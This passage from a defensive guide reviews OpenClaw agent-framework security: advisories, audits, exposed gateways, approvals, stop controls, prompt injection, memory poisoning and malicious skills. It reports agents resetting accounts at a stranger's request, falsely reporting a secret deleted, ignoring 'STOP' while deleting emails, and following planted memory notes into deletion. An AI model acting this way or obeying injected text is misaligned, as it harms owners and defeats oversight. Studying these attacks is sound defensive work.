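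Comparing the results of separate auditors would give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain, which none of these figures measures. Suppose one auditor finds 20 flaws and another finds 30, with 10 on both lists. The second auditor caught half of the first one's flaws, so its 30 may be about half of all the flaws. That would make about 60 in total, and since the two auditors found 40 between them, about 20 would still be unknown. If both auditors use similar AI tools, they will tend to miss the same flaws, and the estimate will be too low.

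### Where the flaws are

In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) classified OpenClaw's advisories by the part of the software where each flaw occurred. They began with 190 advisories in February and expanded to 470 in April.

| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories in February | Advisories in April |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 40 (21%) | 121 (26%) |
| Messaging channels, including checks on senders | 35 (18%) | 119 (25%) |
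| Policy on which commands may run | 46 (24%) | 77 (16%) |
| Handling of the model's tool calls | 40 (21%) | 69 (15%) |
| Sandbox container | 17 (9%) | 39 (8%) |
| Plugins and skills | 7 (4%) | 28 (6%) |
| Text in the model's context | 5 (3%) | 11 (2%) |
| Other | 0 | 6 (1%) |

Most of these flaws are in ordinary access checks. OpenClaw connected to 15 messaging platforms, each with its own code for deciding who could talk to the agent. That code repeatedly relied on identity details that senders could change. The command policy tried to recognise permitted commands from their text, but the same command can be written in many ways. The maintainers don't treat prompt injection alone as a vulnerability, so the low figure for the model's context doesn't mean that prompt injection is rare.

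Suwansathit and colleagues trace the pattern to the way OpenClaw enforces trust. Each part makes its own checks without a common policy, so repairing one check leaves similar checks elsewhere unchanged. The study also identifies three flaws, none rated critical, that together would let an attacker take over the host computer without logging in. These findings weaken Steinberger's case somewhat, because developers can make hundreds of separate repairs without changing the design that keeps producing the flaws. The shares in the table depend on where researchers chose to look, so they are a poor guide to which part is most dangerous.

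Closed products have the same kinds of flaws. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) report on two proprietary agent products that their team at IBM Research tried to break into, with permission, in 2025.

The first product was an assistant that proposes fixes for reported software bugs. Outsiders could hide instructions in a bug report so that the agent would read them but human reviewers wouldn't see them. The product filtered the agent's commands by matching text patterns, much as OpenClaw did. The testers got past the filter and ran their own code on the company's servers. The product's developers had assumed that anyone who asked the agent to look at a bug was consenting to everything it did next.

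The second product let customers build their own agents. The testers again gained control of the container the agents ran in. The container had unrestricted network access and kept data between sessions, so one customer might have seen traces of another's work. When the testers prompted the model to write code that would open a connection for them, it flagged the code as potentially unsafe but ran it anyway.

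Eykholt and colleagues conclude that stricter internal reviews had not kept out weaknesses already familiar from open frameworks. Two products are too few to show whether open or closed agents have more flaws, and the tests didn't measure how quickly each kind of developer fixes them. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that keeping code private is enough to make an agent safe. OpenClaw's published record has an advantage over these findings, because Eykholt and colleagues don't name the products and a prospective customer can't use the results to avoid either one.

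### The same framework with other models and makers

A product built on OpenClaw's code may be more or less secure than the original. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw and five versions from Chinese companies, including Tencent's QClaw and Moonshot AI's KimiClaw. The agents were given 205 malicious tasks in 13 categories that follow the stages of an attack, from gathering information about a system to stealing data and disrupting a business. An attack counted as successful if the agent carried out the task, so the test measured the agents' behaviour and not just flaws in their code.

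All six did badly. Information-gathering attacks succeeded more than 65% of the time on average, probably because administrators also routinely list accounts or network services. QClaw leaked credentials in 86% of the relevant cases.

Both the model and the software around it affected the results. OpenClaw never stole data when it ran on GPT-5.4-Mini, but it did in 20% of cases on Kimi-K2.5. KimiClaw also ran on Kimi-K2.5, but attempts to spread from one computer to others succeeded 67% of the time on KimiClaw and 8% on OpenClaw. These percentages fit 8 and 1 successes out of 12, a gap that is unlikely to be chance. Other comparisons rest on fewer cases. The two products' rates for obtaining outside attack tools, 57% and 14%, fit 4 and 1 out of 7, a gap that could easily be chance.

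All six products come from the same open project, so the test can't show whether openness makes them safer. It does show that the reputation of OpenClaw's code doesn't apply to a company's modified version or to the same code with a different model.

### The Trail of Bits audit

The security company Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw using AI tools and human reviewers. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a machine-written summary of the foundation's own recap, reports 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, of which none were critical, 2 were high severity, 16 medium and 6 low. OpenClaw fixed everything that needed action in version 2.0 (2026.8.1) and in a long-term support release for owners who stay on the older version.

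The auditors reported their findings in 27 private advisories, and nearly all of these reports led to a real fix, compared with fewer than half of public reports. The difference probably comes from careful screening. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, which describes the programme behind the audit, says that security engineers review findings before they reach a project's maintainers. Open code makes such audits easy to arrange. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs across 19 open-source projects in the first week. In a separate effort, Anthropic's Claude flagged 493 issues in 25 projects, according to Constantin's *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (2026).

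OpenAI runs the programme, employs Steinberger and donates to the OpenClaw Foundation, so the audit wasn't fully independent. There is no sign that this softened the results, but a business that plans to rely on OpenClaw might want an audit paid for by someone else.

Several of the flaws arose because OpenClaw checked a permission at one moment and acted on it later, when the situation had changed. Suppose Nadia gives her agent access to a folder of work documents for an all-day job, then withdraws it at noon. If the agent checked its permission only at nine, it will keep reading the documents until the evening. The lesson of the audit is that a framework has to keep checking permissions throughout a long task, so that access ends when the owner withdraws it. With OpenClaw's next release, 2026.8.2, changes to workspace permissions apply to jobs already in progress, according to the release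 notes.

### What version 2.0 changed and what it left off

OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* describes several changes that reduce this gap between checking and acting. An approval now applies only to the exact request, command, session and person it was given for. If a command runs a script, OpenClaw checks that the script is still the one the owner reviewed. Removing a device ends its access, and owners can limit each session to reading, to one workspace or to actions they approve. Passwords and other credentials can reach supported services without passing through the model's prompt.

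The default settings changed less:

| Setting | Default in version 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Connections to the gateway | On an ordinary installation, only from the same computer |
| Messages from strangers | Most chat channels reply with a pairing code and don't pass the message to the agent |
| Commands from the agent | Run directly on the owner's computer without asking |
| Sandbox | Off |
| Credentials in the new local store | Not encrypted on disk |
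| Sessions from before the update | Keep their old permissions |

OpenClaw's *Security* calls the project's defaults conservative. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), which summarises an article in The Register, criticises the disabled sandbox and the unencrypted credentials. They mostly describe different settings. OpenClaw is strict about who can contact the agent but permissive about what the agent can do. The strict settings would stop a stranger from messaging Nadia's agent, but they wouldn't protect it against hostile text in an email she had asked it to read.

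OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* defends these choices by saying that the product is a personal assistant for one trusted operator and that companies have to configure stricter settings themselves. Steinberger complained on similar grounds about the "Agents of Chaos" study, whose researchers had switched off guardrails. But default settings matter most for the users who are least able to judge them. SiliconANGLE reports that the 2.0 setup fills in some options automatically so that new users can start sooner. This also gives them fewer chances to notice the risks. Openness doesn't solve this problem, because the sandbox stays off until the owner turns it on, even though anyone can see that it is off.

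### A fixed project and fixed installations

In February, researchers at the company Oasis found that a malicious website could take control of OpenClaw on a visitor's computer. The project released a fix within 24 hours, and TechRadar's *OpenClaw has yet another major security flaw* urged users to install it. OpenClaw runs on users' machines, so each copy stays vulnerable until someone updates it, whereas a company that runs a closed assistant on its own servers can update everyone at once.

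Suppose 100,000 people run a vulnerable version. The project takes one day to release a fix, and half of the remaining users install it each week. Four weeks after the release, 6,250 copies are still vulnerable. Together, the copies spend about 100,000 days exposed before the fix and about a million after it. Releasing the fix instantly would have cut total exposure by only 9%, while getting users to update twice as fast would have cut it by almost half.

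Public code can make delays in updating more dangerous. Suwansathit and colleagues compared versions of OpenClaw from before and after its patches to understand the flaws, and an attacker can do the same to find flaws in copies that haven't been updated. Owners also have a reason to put off updating, because some security fixes removed features from ordinary users, as Steinberger admits.

OpenClaw can install updates automatically, but since version 2026.8.2 it does so only if the gateway runs as a managed background service. That version also won't finish some plugin updates until the owner has reviewed what the plugin can do. This is sensible, but owners who don't do the review won't get those updates. An add-on can also be out of date when the main program is current. According to the release notes, one optional memory plugin could still install an old image library with known vulnerabilities,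 although the plugin doesn't use the affected part. People who run a company's version of OpenClaw also have to wait for that company to adopt each fix.

### What attackers gain from openness

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI agents. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* quotes its finding that attackers were using agent software designed to test an organisation's own defences. The attackers ran this software on cheap open models, or on other models that resellers gave them illegal access to. Some attacks broke into systems or put services out of action.

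UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* notes that the rise coincided with the release of free, open tools for automated break-in tests. This is fairly good evidence that open software can help attackers, though the timing alone doesn't prove the tools caused the rise. Governments use open models for attacks too. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Russian hackers have retrained open models for their own intelligence needs, which saved them from building models from scratch.

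A provider that discovers an attacker using its closed model can close the account, but no one can recall an open model that people have already downloaded. This advantage of closed models is limited, because the illegal resellers show that people can also get unauthorized access to them.

None of this helps Nadia much in deciding whether to run OpenClaw. The attackers used specialised tools and found weak passwords and neglected systems, and the NCSC saw no new kinds of vulnerability. A closed personal assistant would not have stopped them. The NCSC's findings matter more to people who decide whether to release offensive tools and powerful models. Ordinary owners now have less time to install a fix, because attackers can find in minutes a weakness that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

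### A checklist for judging a framework's security record

A framework with few published vulnerabilities may be secure, or it may have had little scrutiny. These checks are more informative than the total:

- Read the project's definition of a vulnerability. If it excludes something you fear, such as prompt injection, its record doesn't cover that danger.
- Look for repeated causes in the published advisories. Ten similar flaws in different places suggest that the project is repairing symptoms.
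- Find out who paid for the latest audit, which version it covered and whether the maintainers fixed what it found.
- Install a fresh copy on a spare machine and see what the agent can do before you change any settings. Since updates can leave old permissions in place, check an existing installation separately.
- Start a long task, withdraw a permission halfway through and see whether the agent loses access.
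- Check how fixes will reach your own copy, including its plugins. If you use a company's modified version, compare its release dates with those of the original project.
- Look for tests of your particular combination of framework and model. A good result with one model may not hold for another.
- Ask a closed product's maker for the same information. If it won't describe its past flaws or provide an audit, you have only its word that the product is secure.

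## Deciding whose instructions an agent follows and what it can reach

A framework with an excellent security record can still run an agent that obeys the wrong person. According to OpenClaw's trust model, most failures are not clever exploits but cases in which "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." It advises owners to decide who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and to consider the model last, on the assumption that someone will manage to manipulate it. A fuller procedure in the same spirit has seven steps:

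1. List everyone who can get text to the agent.
2. List everything the agent can read, change and send.
3. Remove whatever the task doesn't need.
4. Split agents and their credentials wherever trust differs.
5. Isolate the place where commands run.
6. Require approval for acts that no one can undo.
7. Keep a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on the agent.

The early steps make the later ones easier. If Nadia's agent can't delete mail, she never has to approve a deletion or stop one halfway.

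### Who can get text to the agent

Nadia's list includes the people she chats with and anyone who can email her, send her a calendar invitation or edit a web page that her agent opens. OpenClaw's pairing codes stop strangers from reaching the agent through most chat apps, and the agent responds only in groups she has allowed. *OpenClaw Threat Model* (Huang, 2026) lists gaps that owners can open themselves, such as a setting that accepts messages from anyone. Another setting can put several people's private messages into one session, so the agent may repeat to one person what another told it.

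Email has no pairing step, so Nadia should plan for the agent to mistake some of what it reads there for instructions.

The list can also grow to include anyone on the internet. The gateway is local by default, but many people want remote access. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, describes how this went wrong in early 2026. Owners installed OpenClaw on a rented cloud server and found that it rejected connections from their browsers. Some then added a proxy, a program that passes on outside connections, which made every visitor look local. Others switched off the check on which device was connecting. OpenClaw still required a password or token, but it accepted the single letter "a". A decoy installation that Cruz cites was first probed within minutes, and the more sophisticated attackers ignored the model and tried the gateway's own commands.

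TechTarget's *The OpenClaw security risks every CISO needs to know* reports that the number of exposed installations rose from 679 on 27 January to 31,674 on 8 February. The figures come from the security company Bitsight. Cruz, who works there, explains that the total of more than 30,000 is cumulative, so it includes installations that had gone offline by 8 February.

Other counts used different methods. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* found 21,639 exposed installations on 31 January by searching for the titles of their control pages. SecurityScorecard, another security company, reported 40,214 in February, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. SecurityScorecard's count soon passed 135,000, according to Constantinescu (2026) in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*.

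The best later figure is probably the 63,070 reported in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026), which uses Censys scan data from 31 March. The count includes only machines that had just responded to a scan, and the query is public. *ASTELD* (2026) repeats a report of about 500,000 for late March, eight times as many, but doesn't explain the counting method.

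Exposure probably fell between February and the end of March, but the two companies' methods are too different to say by how much. An exposed installation may still have a strong password that keeps strangers out. CyberDesserts points out that closing the port removes an installation from the count without changing what its agent can do.

Nadia can avoid the problem by leaving the gateway local. She can already reach the agent from the train through her chat app. If she also wants to use the control page from there, she can set up a private network that only her own devices can join.

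### What the agent can read, change and send

To arrange meetings, Nadia's agent needs to read her calendar, add events and message the people she names. It doesn't need to delete mail or run commands.

A tool policy is a firmer limit than an instruction in the prompt, and a limit enforced by the calendar company is firmer still. If the agent's login is read-only, the company's server will reject changes even if the framework has a flaw.

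Command-line access undermines the other limits. An agent with it can run any program its user account can run, including one that handles mail, so removing the mail tool may not cut off its access to mail. Messaging tools can also reach further than owners expect. By default, OpenClaw lets an agent with these tools send messages to other conversations and chat services, so an agent that reads Nadia's family chat could post in her company's Slack until she restricts it.

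### Why a shared agent gives everyone all its powers

Suppose Nadia shares her agent with two colleagues, Ines and Paul. The agent holds one set of logins. If Paul asks for Nadia's mail, the framework requests it with Nadia's login, and the mail company's server has no way to detect that the request came from Paul. The only safeguard is the model's judgment, which is based on text. Computer scientists use the term "confused deputy" for a program that misuses its authority on someone else's behalf.

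In its trust model, OpenClaw openly accepts that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority. Session labels only route messages to the right conversation. OpenClaw also offers named roles for teammates, but describes them as guardrails, not isolation.

Suppose the shared agent can use three people's mailboxes and calendars, and the command line of an office computer where Ines produces weekly reports. If each person can reach all seven resources through the agent, there are 21 routes. Each person needs their own mailbox and calendar, and Ines also needs the command line, so the work requires only seven routes. The other 14 serve no purpose and could do harm.

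In the split design, each colleague has a personal agent for mail and calendar, and Ines has a second agent that can use the command line but not mail. Each personal agent can see when the other two colleagues are free, but nothing else in their calendars, so that it can find an hour that suits all three.

| Possible harm | One shared agent | Four separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Routes from one colleague to another's mail or full calendar | 12 | 0 |
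| Colleagues who can run commands without needing to | 2 | 0 |
| Mailboxes and calendars that one hostile email could affect | 6 | 2 |
| Mailboxes from which a hostile email could reach the command line | 3 | 0 |
| Mailboxes that one mistaken clean-up could empty | 3 | 1 |

If the colleagues trust one another completely, they may not mind what the top two rows describe, and OpenClaw supports a gateway for such a team. But trust won't protect them from hostile emails or mistakes. With the split, someone has to update four installations and manage their logins, and a hostile email to Paul could still make his agent leak his own mail.

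Running all four agents on one gateway would not fully separate them, because OpenClaw's defaults let any agent outside a sandbox read the others' conversations and send them messages. A hostile email could then make Paul's assistant ask Ines's command-line agent to run a command. OpenClaw therefore recommends separate gateways and credentials, ideally under separate operating-system users or on separate computers. With separate users, the command-line agent also can't simply open the files that store the other agents' passwords.

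### "Agents of Chaos" and Steinberger's reply

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when outsiders can talk to an agent. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six live OpenClaw agents. Each agent had its own virtual machine, files and a command line, and the agents used Discord (a group chat service) and email. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The paper describes eleven case studies, nearly all of them failures, and five more cases where the attack did not work as planned.

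In one case, a researcher emailed someone else's agent, called Ash, and asked it to keep a made-up password secret. The researcher then asked Ash to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting mail, so it proposed resetting its whole email account, and it asked the researcher rather than its owner for confirmation. The reset cut Ash off from its mail, and its owner had to reinstall the software. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the owner found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

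Steinberger responded on OpenClaw's website that the researchers had run the agents with administrator rights, broad command-line access, guardrails disabled and no sandbox, then presented the results as what users get by default. He says the paper has since acknowledged that guardrails were off. He mainly argues that each OpenClaw agent is meant for one trusted person, because sharing an agent with untrusted people also gives them access to its tools. He advises companies to use separate agents and credentials and turn on the sandbox.

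His complaint about the settings is only partly fair. The paper confirms that the agents had unrestricted command lines and, in some cases, administrator rights. But ordinary users also start without a sandbox, and the May version of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* already describes running commands without approval as the default. The virtual machines also kept the agents away from the researchers' own computers, whereas an agent installed normally on a laptop runs directly on the user's computer.

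The one-person rule explains more of the failures, but not all of them:

| What happened | Would one trusted person per agent have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| Ash gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails and the full text of nine | Yes |
| Jarvis refused to reveal a Social Security number, then sent a non-owner the whole email containing it | Yes |
| A researcher took the owner's display name in a new private chat, and Ash deleted its own memory files on request | Yes, if the framework checked the account and not the name |
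| Ash reset its email account at a non-owner's request | Only if Ash also ignored requests that arrived by email |
| Ash reported deleting a secret that was still in the mailbox | No |
| Ash turned a request to monitor a file into two background scripts with no end | No, since an owner could make the same request |

Email is the main gap in Steinberger's reply, because an agent with only one trusted person in its chat app can still receive requests from everyone who knows its email address. His reply also doesn't address the false report of success or the endless scripts, neither of which depended on who was asking. An owner should therefore check the result of any important task in the mailbox or folder itself, as Ash's owner did.

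Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures were possible, so their study can't establish how often they happen. They tested early software with models from the beginning of 2026, and newer models may well refuse more of these requests.

A model's refusal is an unreliable way to limit what an agent does. One researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied, although they had the same owner and ran on the same model. In another case, an agent named Jarvis refused to alter stored emails, although it shared a disk with the mail server and could have changed them. That was the right outcome, but it depended on the model's refusal.

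### Isolating the commands

OpenClaw's *Modes, scope, and backend* describes three sandbox modes: "off", "all" and "non-main", which sandboxes every session except the agent's main one. In the version Shapira and colleagues used, the half-hourly heartbeat ran in the main session. Under "non-main", a hostile email could therefore reach an unsandboxed session if Nadia's heartbeat checks her mail. "All" is safer for an agent that reads anything from outside.

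Some owners put the whole gateway in a container instead. OpenClaw's container images accept outside connections by default, so an owner who does this for safety could expose the gateway by accident. They need to restrict the connection or set a strong password first.

A sandbox also doesn't protect anything the owner connects to it. If the sandbox holds a login that can delete Nadia's mail, the agent can use that login to delete her mail.

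### Approvals and the inbox deletion

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, lost control of her own OpenClaw agent in February 2026. She had told it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026). This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was much larger, and by her account the framework lost the instruction when it compacted the conversation. The agent deleted hundreds of emails (OECD, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, 2026).

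Yue was the agent's only user and an expert, so the one-person rule didn't help. The approval requirement failed because it existed only as a sentence in the prompt. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the agent later apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again, but this promise was also only text.

With a read-only login, the agent could only have made suggestions. An approval enforced by the framework would also have survived compaction, because the framework checks each command after the model requests it. The current version of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes an optional "ask" mode in which commands on the owner's list run immediately and anything else waits for an answer. If no one answers, OpenClaw refuses the command by default.

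A rule on the list can allow more than the owner intends. Yue's agent handled Gmail through a command-line program called gog. A rule that allows gog would let the agent delete messages as well as search them, so the owner should add a pattern that permits only searches. OpenClaw's "always allow" button covers only one exact command in one folder. But when OpenClaw runs OpenAI's Codex, a permanent approval for an MCP tool covers that tool with any arguments. If Nadia grants this approval for a tool that sends mail, the agent can send any message to anyone.

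Approval also has to come from the right person, and the researcher Ash asked was not that person. An agent that controls the screen could click its own approval button. OpenClaw's Mac app blocks its own screen control while an approval request is pending, but the block doesn't cover browser automation or other companies' automation software.

The other problem is that people stop reading approval requests when they get too many. Cruz describes users clicking through OpenClaw's installation warnings to get the program running, and they would probably do the same with daily requests. Suppose Nadia's agent runs 60 commands a day, three of which delete, pay or send something. Over 100 days, it runs 6,000 commands, including 300 she can't undo. Ten of the 6,000 are harmful, and nine of those are among the 300.

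If OpenClaw asks about every command, Nadia might read one request in five carefully and catch two of the ten harmful commands. If it asks only about the 300, she might read nine in ten carefully and catch eight. At ten seconds each, reading all 6,000 requests carefully would take her nearly 17 hours, while reading the 300 would take 50 minutes. These numbers are invented, but a user can catch more harmful commands when asked less often if attention falls steeply as requests increase.

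There are several ways to reduce the number of requests without giving up control:

- **Make acts reversible.** The agent can archive mail instead of deleting it, and write drafts instead of sending them.
- **Group the requests.** Nadia can review one list of 40 emails to delete more easily than 40 separate questions.
- **Let the sandbox do more of the work.** OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes how Codex limits what commands can touch, usually to the current workspace, and turns network access off by default. A separate policy determines when it must ask.
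- **Screen the requests automatically.** In OpenClaw's "auto" mode, a reviewer can allow a command of low or medium risk once, refuse it or pass it to the owner. If the reviewer is a model, it may miss the same dangers as the agent.

### A stop control outside the agent

Yue's screenshots show her writing "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent kept running commands. They don't show whether the model received her messages. Either way, she asked the agent to stop through the same channel she used to give it work. It stopped only after she ran to her Mac mini and killed all the processes on it.

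An agent can't reliably stop itself either. In "Agents of Chaos", Ash announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, then responded to the next person who wrote. Its two background scripts could also keep running after its turn had ended. A stop control therefore has to end the gateway, any commands in progress and any jobs the agent has left behind.

Nadia should have at least two ways to stop the agent. She can shut down the computer or virtual machine remotely, through a service the agent can't control. She can also withdraw the agent's access on her mail provider's website, which she can do from her phone even if the computer at home doesn't respond. This won't recall emails already sent, but the agent won't be able to send more once the provider rejects its login.

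About 58% of organisations say they monitor their AI agents, but only 37% say they can stop one, according to figures from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, cited by TechTarget.

The damage a misbehaving agent does depends on how fast it works and how long the user takes to stop it. An agent that deletes 50 emails a minute will have deleted 200 if the user needs four minutes to stop it. If the mail tool allows only five deletions a minute, it will have deleted only 20. The user can measure their own stopping time by giving the agent a long, harmless job, leaving the house and trying to stop it from their phone.

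## Guarding an agent against hostile text and hostile add-ons

Tight permissions limit the damage a fooled agent can do, but they don't stop people from fooling it. An agent that arranges meetings has to read email from people its owner doesn't control, and it may also use skills that strangers wrote.

### Why a model can't reliably tell data from instructions

Most software keeps commands and data apart. If Nadia types "delete all bookings" into the name field of a booking form, a well-written program stores it as a name. A language model has no such separation and receives Nadia's request, the tool definitions and Owen's email as one sequence of text. The role labels that rank messages are only markers inside that sequence, and the model has learned to follow them but sometimes fails to.

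*Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) traces prompt injection to this mixing of trusted and untrusted text. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) explains that outside text can also imitate the markers, so the model may mistake part of an email for a message from the owner.

A rule to ignore every instruction in an email wouldn't work either. If Owen writes "Please send me the restaurant's address", Nadia probably wants her agent to do it. If a stranger writes "Please send me Nadia's address", she doesn't. The two requests have the same form, so the model has to infer which one she would approve of.

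### Three abilities that are dangerous together

An agent can leak secrets to an outsider if it can read private data, reads untrusted text that may contain the outsider's instructions, and has a way to send information out. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the leak, but an agent that can't send information out can still mislead Nadia.

Most useful assistants have all three. A way to send data out is also easy to overlook, because an agent that can't send email may still be able to open a web address that contains private text.

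*Trojan's Whisper* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list for OpenClaw, but its third item is the ability to act without asking, which covers harm that involves no leak, such as deleting files.

### How memory makes a planted instruction last

An agent with lasting memory may save an instruction from a hostile email and act on it weeks later, when the agent has more permissions and the email is long gone. Without such memory, the email can affect only the session in which the agent reads it.

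MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, investigated four OpenClaw cases from January and February 2026. One involved control pages exposed to the internet, one a flaw in the code and one a poisoned skill. In the fourth, researchers at HiddenLayer showed that a web page could trick the model into running a script, which then added instructions to the agent's future prompts. From then on, an attacker could send the agent new commands from a remote server. MITRE found that OpenClaw stored web text, the owner's commands and skill output in the same way, without recording how far to trust each item or when it should expire.

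Agents also tend to trust their own notes. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) tested this without an outside attacker. They used a system prompt to give one agent a harmful aim that it couldn't carry out in its own session. A second agent then started with a normal prompt, an unrelated task and the first agent's memory. In one scenario, the first agent's aim was to delete a folder, but it had only read access, so it left a note. The second agent, whose task was to save some code changes, followed the note and deleted the team's only copy of its operating manuals.

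Across 11 models and 20 scenarios, the whole chain succeeded in 58% of runs when the first agent's prompt stated the aim outright, and in 18% when it described only the agent's values. Planted aims could survive 100 sessions of unrelated work. The researchers made the first agent misbehave on purpose, so these figures don't measure how often memory goes wrong in ordinary use. But an outsider who got a single instruction into an agent's memory would benefit from the same trust.

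### Why a low failure rate is not enough

An agent that reads mail all year gives attackers many chances. If each hostile item succeeds with probability *p*, and the items succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.5% and Nadia's agent reads 200 hostile items, the chance that it resists all of them is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance that at least one attack succeeds is therefore about 63%.

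| Chance that one item succeeds | 20 items | 200 items | 2,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.05% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.005% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

To keep the risk from 200 items down to 1%, the agent could fall for only about one item in 20,000.

Real attempts aren't fully independent. VentureBeat reports tests from February 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have reached 86% by the tenth, but the measured figure was 78.6% after 200. Attacks probably succeeded quickly in some situations and kept failing in others, in which case the formula overstates the risk. Even so, repeated attempts more than quadrupled the success rate.

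### What tests of recent agents found

The results depend heavily on what the agent is doing. In the screen-control test, Opus 4.6 still failed 57.1% of the time by the 200th attempt with safeguards on. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

It also did well in a public challenge described by Willison (2026), in which people emailed an OpenClaw agent to try to extract a secret. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded, though Google suspended the agent's account for receiving too much mail. The agent was prompted never to reveal credentials, run commands or change its own files because of an email. If the attempts were independent, this result would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.05%. At that rate, there would be a 9.5% chance that at least one of 200 hostile emails would succeed.

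| Model | What the agent did | Attacks | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Read email in OpenClaw | 6,000 attempts by the public | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browsed the web, with safeguards | An attacker that adapted to the model, in 129 environments | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Used connectors to outside services | OpenAI's tests | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Called functions | OpenAI's tests | About 9% |

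The Opus 4.8 figure comes from VentureBeat, which also notes that the model did worse than its predecessor in coding tests, so a newer model isn't necessarily safer in every setting. NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, reported the GPT-5.6 figures. Each laboratory designs its own attacks, so the table can't show which company's model is safer.

Newer models are probably harder to fool. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside company, and OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

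An agent that resists injected commands can still cause harm through a series of permitted steps. *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to email a weekly report to the client contact listed in a shared document. The agent is allowed to open the document, look up the contact, export the report and send mail. But if someone has tampered with the information that links these steps, the agent sends an internal report outside the company.

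Jung and colleagues simulated 30 services with 914 tools and used an AI system to search for such paths. Harm occurred in 7.6% of 250 scenarios with Claude Opus 4.8, 18.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 19.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.6% with GLM-5.2. The scenarios included several causes besides prompt injection. Everyday rates should be much lower because the search was designed to find failures.

### How a harmful skill gets into an agent

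A skill reaches Nadia's agent through a supply chain in which someone publishes it on a registry such as ClawHub and she installs it. Its text can then enter the prompt, and its scripts can run with whatever access the agent has. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that publishing on ClawHub in early 2026 took only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old. Popularity wasn't a reliable sign of safety either. In MITRE's poisoned-skill case, researchers exploited weaknesses in the registry to make their demonstration skill look trustworthy, and it passed 4,000 downloads within an hour.

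Written instructions can do as much harm as code, because the agent carries them out. OpenSourceMalware found skills that contained no malicious code, only instructions for the reader to first install a program from a website that hosted the malware.

A skill's instructions and code can also look harmless separately but do harm together. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for editing presentations whose instructions end with a mandatory backup. The backup script uploads the file to a stranger's server. A reviewer who reads only the instructions or only the script can miss the attack, because the backup seems like a sensible precaution and the script looks like an ordinary upload.

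A malicious skill can cause harm without ordering the agent to do anything. Liu, Tan and colleagues wrote 26 malicious skills that added guidance to OpenClaw's prompt at start-up. One described the folders that store a project's history as disposable clutter. When a user later asked the agent to free disk space, it deleted them. Across six models, these attacks succeeded between 16.0% and 64.2% of the time, and existing scanners missed 94% of the skills.

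### Why the counts of malicious skills differ

Published counts for ClawHub range from 76 to more than 1,000. They differ in date and in what the researchers counted.

ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) covers the first days of the attacks and includes skills on GitHub. The security company Antiy traced skills to the accounts that published them. Snyk, another security company, counted only skills that its staff had confirmed by hand, and they didn't have time to review everything their scanner flagged (*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, 2026). Zhao and colleagues combined a scanner, trial runs and manual review. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports the registry's own automated verdicts.

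| Date in 2026 | Who counted | Malicious skills | Skills examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January to 1 February | ThaiCERT | Over 230 | Not stated |
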